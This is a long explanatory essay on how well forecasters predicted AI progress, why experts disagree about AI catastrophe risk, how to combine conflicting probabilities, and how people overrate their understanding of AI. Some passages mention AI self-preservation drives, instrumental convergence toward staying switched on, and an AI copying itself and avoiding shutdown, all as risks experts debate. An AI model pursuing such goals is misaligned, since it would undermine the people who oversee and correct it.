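The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers.

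| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
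| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were good. Two were almost exactly right, and the others missed in both directions. The same people did worse on risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the weapons forecast was a serious underestimate.

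*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so these findings suit him, but he is open about his own forecasting mistakes.

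In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks he made two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misjudged how fast low scores can grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and at the same pace a score of 10% would rise to 20%, not 12%.

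Hardly anyone foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86 if the solution stands. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

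*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives a very different picture. It tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five of its twelve predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold and have early deadlines, so a list of them will contain many failures. Company leaders can also be right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date, and Todd's rule allows them up to an extra year.

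### From test scores to jobs

The remaining wrong forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected computers to read scans better than any human within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) notes that the profession still exists a decade later and cites a projection that it will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

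In a June 2026 interview, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that hospitals needed a fixed number of scans, but when AI helps radiologists work faster, each scan gets cheaper and hospitals do more of them. He had also taken one former student as his model of a radiologist. The student didn't much like people and had found a job that involved only reading scans, but most radiologists do much more than that. Hinton's forecast depended on how hospitals work as well as on what the networks could do, and he was an expert only on the networks.

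Hinton overestimated how fast AI would displace one profession, but most forecasters since then have underestimated how fast AI would improve. This record gives no general reason to discount warnings, so it doesn't support the conclusion of Townhall, a conservative American site, that politicians shouldn't regulate AI based on predictions like Hinton's.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes it more puzzling that growth and jobs have changed so little. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But people have both underestimated and overestimated social effects. The AI Digest forecasters expected AI companies to earn about half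 the revenue they did, and expected three times as much public concern as there was.

Test scores may be a poor guide to how well AI models do ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks their own staff give to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for faulty tools and impossible requests, and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates converted from the models' general test scores to METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

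Some of that gap comes from how METR measures. It times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the project might finish the same task in a fraction of the time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while much real work has neither. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest general test scores.

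A person who forecast METR's chart perfectly could therefore be badly wrong about how many programmers a firm will employ next year. To predict that, they would also need to know how messy the firm's work is and, as Hinton found with scans, whether customers will want more of it when it gets cheaper.

### From test scores to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. If skill on short-term questions carried over to forecasting catastrophe, the most accurate participants might have leaned towards high or low estimates of the danger.

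A layperson can't use these scores to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI and the specialists' much higher one. Short-term forecasting skill could still be useful for long-term questions. The groups differed little in accuracy, and with only 38 questions, each person's score contains a lot of luck, which would hide a weak connection.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, has been tested on both long-range and short-range forecasts. Around 2020 she estimated when AI would match people by comparing how much computing power this might take with how quickly companies were acquiring it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up well, but her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. In the AI Digest survey, which covered only the year ahead, she came third out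 of 421.

### Lucky winners

The forecaster with the best record may not be the one to believe, because among many forecasters some will do well by luck. Suppose nobody in the AI Digest survey had any skill, and each of the 421 people tossed a coin to decide whether to go above or below the median forecast on each of the five tests. About 13 of them (421 ÷ 2⁵) would still have been on the right side all five times.

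The problem is worse because the five results are not independent. When models improve quickly, scores tend to rise on every test at once, so someone who always expects fast progress looks right about nearly everything after really making only one guess. Progress was fast during Todd's 18 months and in the years after the 2022 tournament, so the tournament's four big misses on AI are closer to one miss than to four. Company leaders may have done well because they see new models early, or because they always expect a lot. We can't tell which from a period of fast progress. If progress slowed, people who had done well only because they always expect it to be fast would drop to the bottom of the table.

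A whole profession can forecast well once and badly the next time. The AI researchers who answered Grace's survey in 2016 had a good record, but their colleagues' answers in 2022 were years off on almost every milestone reached soon afterwards.

It is fairer to pick the winners first and then score them on new questions. The 2022 tournament did this for superforecasters, whose earlier successes were often on geopolitical questions. They easily beat the public, so their earlier success was probably not just luck. But they did no better than the experts overall, and worse on AI.

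The next large batch of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will score 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98, where lower is better, but otherwise the superforecasters will win by less than 0.01.

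## Why do specialists disagree, and what should an onlooker conclude?

An onlooker can't yet tell from forecasting records whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to trust, but knowing why the estimates differ may help. If one side had never looked at the other's arguments, the onlooker could reasonably give that side's opinion less weight. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suspects that many AI specialists who are not worried have never looked at the arguments of those who are.

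Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, and their answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. LeCun and Hinton fit these descriptions fairly well, but many respondents fit neither. Of those who answered, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

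Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right, because 37% knew at least a little about it.) The better people knew the idea, the less likely they were to call the risks overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

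However, the link is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Only one in ten of those invited replied, and people who care about the subject may have been more willing to do so. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and their average ratings probably come from seven people, since they are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

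Even a strong link between familiarity with safety research and worry about AI would not show which side is right. People who trust homeopathy probably know its vocabulary better than most chemists do, and people who trust vaccines probably know more immunology than people who refuse them. Knowledge goes with belief in both cases, but only vaccines work. People study what they already take seriously, so worry may lead to familiarity as easily as the reverse. A sceptic could also point out that the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning.

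Field ran a small experiment in which respondents each read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

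The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much stronger test in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from its 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were safety researchers and others who knew AI well, and the organisers expected their estimates to exceed 10%.

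The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's writings on the subject and questioned specialists on AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind. All the participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

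The sceptics and the worried group were estimating the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that would keep either the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

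The gap does not seem to be due to ignorance of the other side's case, because each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Most of the sceptics were not AI researchers, so the result doesn't refute Field's suggestion about that profession. But it shows that intelligent people can study the case for worry for 80 hours and remain unconvinced. Stubbornness of this kind is common among academics too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

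Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

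Part of the reason is mathematical, since a confident sceptic has to expect to remain sceptical. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone's estimate is 0.1%, they can think there is at most a 10% chance that the answer to any one question will raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely, with a median forecast in each of about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the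 future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

### The same evidence from different starting points

These disagreements often came from assumptions that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI doing something dangerous.

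Specialists who start with different estimates of the risk can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose both sides see a new result and agree that it is five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. A person who started at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, moves to odds of 5 to 3, or 62.5%. A person who started at 0.1% moves to about 0.5%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. To move the sceptic from 0.1% to 25%, the result would have to be more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

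Another part of the gap comes from how the bad outcome is defined. When the organisers asked about AI ending humanity or ruining it for a million years, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. The medians rose to 1% and 32% when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a steep fall in human well-being, they were 30% and 40%. People who hear only the first pair of figures would probably not guess that the two groups are so close on the broader question.

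People can also agree on a probability but differ in what they value. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and several others on that side found their own low estimates worrying. Someone who cares mainly about what AI could do for medicine might accept the same 1% for the sake of faster progress. Values may also distort the estimates. In Field's survey, people who wanted human-level AI soon tended to agree that AIs could always be switched off, and people who never wanted it tended to disagree. The survey can't show whether wanting human-level AI led the first group to think it was safe, or the other way round.

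### Forecasts in late 2026

Specialists still disagree about the near future, though many have moved in the same direction. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

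Zvi Mowshowitz thought this went slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding a company that aims to automate all work, expects it to take longer. He gave his figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November. Erdil and his co-founder told Patel in an earlier interview that they thought artificial general intelligence was three decades away, so he too seems to have moved towards earlier dates. The table compares these forecasts with the median expert's in spring 2026 on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

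| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
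| Erdil | Full automation | Median date of 2040 |
| Median LEAP expert | AI better than most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, probably by 2050 |

The 2027 date is for AI that a company would prefer to its best researchers, which could arrive years before machines do every job, the event dated 2040. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance to something close to what Erdil gives 20%, even though Erdil's forecast allows an extra year. Erdil is also far from the most sceptical person in the table. Erdil expects full automation by 2040, whereas a LEAP expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

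Some of these people have also seen different evidence, since Anthropic's own staff, METR and the public each have access to different information. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce their estimate, and Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Yet people who read the same public version also reacted differently. The AI Futures Project called the speed-up very unexpected, while Mowshowitz thought what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their work should have changed people's minds months earlier.

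Anyone who listens to a single specialist is likely to underestimate how uncertain the future is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked the panel's 339 experts for a range of possible outcomes as well as a best guess. Across the questions, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

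Suppose one expert predicts that AI will assist with 10% of working hours in some future year, another predicts 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of five points. Each forecast then has a variance of 5² = 25. The two predictions each lie five points from their average of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. The total variance is 50, which gives a standard deviation of about seven points. A person who heard only one expert and accepted that expert's error margin would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 1.4.

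The panel disagreed sharply on some questions. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. OpenAI produced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, within about a year.

### Who becomes a specialist

People's existing beliefs influence which research field they join. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 100 already think that AI is very dangerous. If half of those 100 go into AI safety, and only 1% of the other 900 do, the field gains 50 worried people and nine others. About 85% of its members will then be worried, even if none of them has learned anything since they were students, so a survey of the field would mostly measure who joined it.

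Selection affects the other side as well. People who expect AI to be a disaster may refuse to build it, and people who think it is overhyped may choose a different career, so those who work in the laboratories will tend to be hopeful about it. A large majority in a self-selected field is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though this doesn't show that either group is mistaken. Earthquake researchers also chose their field because they thought earthquakes mattered, and that doesn't make them wrong. An onlooker learns more from people who changed their minds, in either direction, after joining the field.

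Members of a small field also influence each other. Mother Jones calls AI safety "a small world" and points out that two of its most alarmed people, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married. Their warnings may both be right, but they are probably less independent than warnings from two strangers. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative questions for either group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among peers the participants trusted would suggest that something important had come to light.

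The researchers chose participants because they disagreed with one another, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% don't show what specialists in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the specialists in the worried group. LEAP has a much broader panel and found only small differences among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. Specialists' views seem to depend less on their profession than on their circle within it.

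### When equals disagree

Philosophers have asked what people should do when someone equally intelligent and well informed disagrees with them. In a standard example from David Christensen, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one gets $43 and the other $45.

Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view, on which each friend should now think that the two answers are equally likely to be right. Before they did the sum, each would have said that if they disagreed, the mistake was as likely to be their own as the other's. Neither has reason to change that estimate just because one of the answers is their own.

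Other philosophers reply that this ignores the evidence itself. The numbers on the bill add up to one total, and a friend who added them correctly has good grounds for believing it, whatever total the other friend got. Thomas Kelly has argued along these lines that if one person reasons well from the evidence and another reasons badly, they shouldn't both have to move to the middle. On this "steadfast" view, a person may keep their own reading of the evidence. But the friend who added wrongly feels just as sure, and will follow the same advice. The equal weight view has a problem too. Many able philosophers reject it, so its supporters should, by their own rule, be much less sure of it.

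*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann that two perfectly rational people can't hold different probabilities if they started with the same ones and each knows what the other now believes, knows that the other knows, and so on. This seems to support those who expect disagreement to disappear, but the paper adds that people rarely start with the same probabilities. The participants in the 2023 debate knew each other's estimates very well and still disagreed, probably partly because they had different ideas about how the world usually changes.

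An onlooker who knows little about AI can't hold to their own reading of the evidence, as a specialist might, because they don't have one. They also can't assume that two disagreeing specialists deserve equal weight. The argument for equal weight depends on knowing that the two are equally reliable, and being unable to tell which is better doesn't establish that. The onlooker does have the advantage of having no pride to protect, since neither answer is their own.

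### Averaging 1% and 90%

Suppose one specialist puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 90%. Someone who has no reason to prefer either may want to take the average, which is

(1% + 90%) / 2 = 45.5%

Another common method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The first specialist's odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the second's are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

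√(0.0101 × 9) ≈ 0.30

Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability of 0.30/1.30, or about 23%. This is half the earlier answer, though it comes from the same two opinions.

The simple average is right if one of the two specialists has the correct probability and the onlooker has no reason to favour either. It barely changes as the sceptic becomes more confident. One sceptic in the 2023 debate began at 0.0000001%, and averaging that with 90% still gives 45%.

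The geometric mean treats both specialists as wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. In the example, it multiplies the sceptic's odds by about 30 and divides the other's by about 30. One advantage is that if new evidence leads both specialists to multiply their odds by five, the combined odds also rise fivefold. But one extremely confident specialist can dominate the result. With the sceptic who began at 0.0000001%, the answer falls to about one in 10,000, so an onlooker who uses this method should be sure that such confidence is justified.

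Both methods can also go wrong when the specialists know different things. If the two started from the same probability and then saw completely separate evidence, the onlooker should combine the evidence instead of averaging the conclusions. This means multiplying the specialists' odds together and dividing by the odds they started with. The result is about 8% if they both started at 50%, and 45% if they both started at 10%. Somebody who doesn't know how the specialists reached their opinions can't tell which of these calculations to do.

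None of the results settles the dispute. When one specialist says 1% and the other says 90%, the average is 45.5%, which both would say is badly wrong. Averaging gives the onlooker no new information about AI, and it hides how much depends on which specialist is more reliable. Learning that would greatly change the onlooker's estimate, whereas it would change nothing if both specialists had said 45.5%.

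Reporting the spread of expert forecasts as well as the median is more informative. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for a survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, suggests giving a minimum and a maximum probability where people are mostly ignorant. Suppose a die has a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, since all three hidden faces might have stars. Any single number between these would be a guess about the hidden faces.

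Someone who has to act can check whether their decision would change across the range of estimates, since it may not. For example, one sceptic in the 2023 debate thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

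## How well do people judge their own understanding of AI?

People who hear specialists disagree still have to decide how much weight to give their existing beliefs about AI. To do that well, they need to know how much they understand. Psychologists have a simple test for this, and most people who take it find that they understand less than they thought.

### Rate, explain, rate again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and the Yale psychologist Frank Keil published in 2002 on how well people understand ordinary things. They first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated their understanding of how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote an explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required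 understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding lower than they had at the start.

Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. A person who uses a chatbot every day could easily make the same mistake about it. There is some direct evidence of the illusion with AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues that found it in people who had read explanations of AI systems.

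### Borrowed understanding

People may also feel that they understand something because other people do. Sloman and Rabb (2016) tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* by describing an invented natural phenomenon without explaining it. They added either that scientists understood it or that scientists did not yet understand it. People rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon, although they had learned nothing about how it worked.

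In the second experiment, Sloman and Rabb added a version in which scientists understood the phenomenon but kept the explanation secret. People who were told this did not rate their own understanding any higher. Sloman and Rabb conclude that people feel they understand something better when others understand it, but only if they think they could get the explanation.

This sense of understanding, which comes from believing that others understand, appeared in all four of their experiments. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found it in China, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*. Sloman sees it as a side effect of how people divide up knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. Some people are lawyers, others can repair a gearbox, and everyone relies on what other people know.

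Sloman and Rabb did not test AI, so applying their results to it is inference. Frontier AI should give people little of this borrowed sense of understanding, because its makers say they don't fully understand it and keep much of what they do know secret. But this can only affect people who know those facts. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules a chatbot follows will assume the programmers understand those rules, and may therefore feel that they understand the chatbot a little themselves. A chatbot will also give an explanation of how it works to anyone who asks, so people may think they have access to a full explanation when nobody has one.

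### What people think a chatbot does

In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults, 33% said that AI learns to write from rules that programmers wrote down, and 39% chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research ran the survey, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the data.

Respondents did worse when asked what happens when someone types a question into a chatbot. Only one answer was counted as correct by the pollsters, and 28% chose it: the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person writes each reply. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% correct.

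The question was not entirely fair. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "next-token prediction" as a misconception, so the answer the pollsters counted as correct is disputed. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply, and some of the 45% may have had this in mind. Still, nobody keeps a database with an exact answer to every question, and people who believe in one are likely to trust a chatbot's answers too much. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means an AI makes things up. Chatbot users did slightly worse on this question than people who never use chatbots (49% against 52%).

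Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a newer survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 48% said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The survey didn't test whether people understood AI better. About half used chatbots. Of those who did, nearly four in ten were very or extremely confident in their ability to use them, and about one in six had little or no confidence.

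### Confidence with a chatbot's help

Someone who wants to understand AI may well ask a chatbot about it. Several experiments have tested whether people can judge how well they did on a task with a chatbot's help. The main ones used logic problems and general questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people understand AI.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they solved about 13, three more than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had solved about 17. In a second study, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group without AI and paid people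 extra for judging their scores accurately. The results were similar.

Most people sent ChatGPT only one message per problem, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer, so they had little evidence of their own about whether it was right.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Current models would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so a user's estimate of 17 correct answers might now be about right or even too low. The estimate would be more accurate only because the model had improved, and the user might be no better at noticing a wrong answer.

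Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with more AI literacy, especially more technical knowledge of AI, were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people described their own knowledge and skills. People who overrate themselves on a questionnaire probably also overestimate their test scores, and this alone could produce the result, so it doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves. Self-ratings may also be a poor measure of skill. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how well they managed a chatbot in a science task nor how well they did on the task.

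A smaller experiment, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, is closer to the situation of someone who asks a chatbot to explain AI. In it, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first asked a customised ChatGPT the questions and got answers the researchers had prepared. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between their predictions and their later ratings, and they wrote less accurate explanations than the second group. Each group had only about 34 students, so the experiment needs repeating, but it suggests that a conversation with a chatbot can leave people more confident and less knowledgeable than reading the same words.

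The length of an answer may be part of the reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on AI and self-assessment, including experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. In those experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch argues that people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce, and that AI improves that quality much faster than it improves their understanding.

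People who use AI sometimes underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised with or without AI, then predicted their scores on a six-question test. Every group guessed too low, by an average of about half a question to one question, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Misjudging themselves can also lead people to trust AI too little. In another experiment Koch describes, with 249 people, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject good advice from an AI system.

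### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

People often explain overconfidence with the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how well they had done, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. If they were right, the people who know least about AI would also be the least able to notice how little they know.

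Critics reply that ordinary statistics would produce much of this pattern even if low performers were no worse at judging themselves. Suppose that the average score on a 20-question test is 10 and that people are a little optimistic, so that their average estimate is 12. Test scores depend partly on luck, and people judge themselves imprecisely, so estimates follow scores only loosely. Say that each extra point on the test goes with an extra 0.3 points in the average estimate:

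estimate = 12 + 0.3 × (score − 10)

People who scored 5 will then think, on average, that they scored 10.5, which is 5.5 too high. People who scored 15 will think they scored 13.5, which is 1.5 too low. A chart of these results would look like Kruger and Dunning's, although the same formula applies to everyone. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people who are extreme on one imprecise measure to be closer to average on another. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which examines which Canadian adults overrate their skills, avoids subtracting test scores from self-ratings for this reason.

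Fernandes and colleagues point out that large studies have replicated the Dunning–Kruger pattern. But a large sample alone does not answer the critics, because regression to the mean appears in large samples too. Researchers also have to show that low performers are worse at telling which of their own answers are right. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that regression to the mean explains some of the effect, but that researchers still debate how much.

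The critics' argument is about the difference between weak and strong performers. Regression to the mean makes low scorers look too confident and high scorers too modest, but it can't explain why a whole group overestimated its average score by four points. Fernandes and colleagues found that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared among people using ChatGPT, with weak and strong performers alike overconfident. A layperson therefore shouldn't assume that only ignorant people misjudge themselves, or that doing well with AI makes someone a good judge of how well they did.

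### Programmers against the clock

People who work with AI professionally can misjudge it too. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, on software projects they regularly contributed to. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. For those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

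*IACDM* (2026), a paper on software development with AI, reports that programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed for tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut that time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

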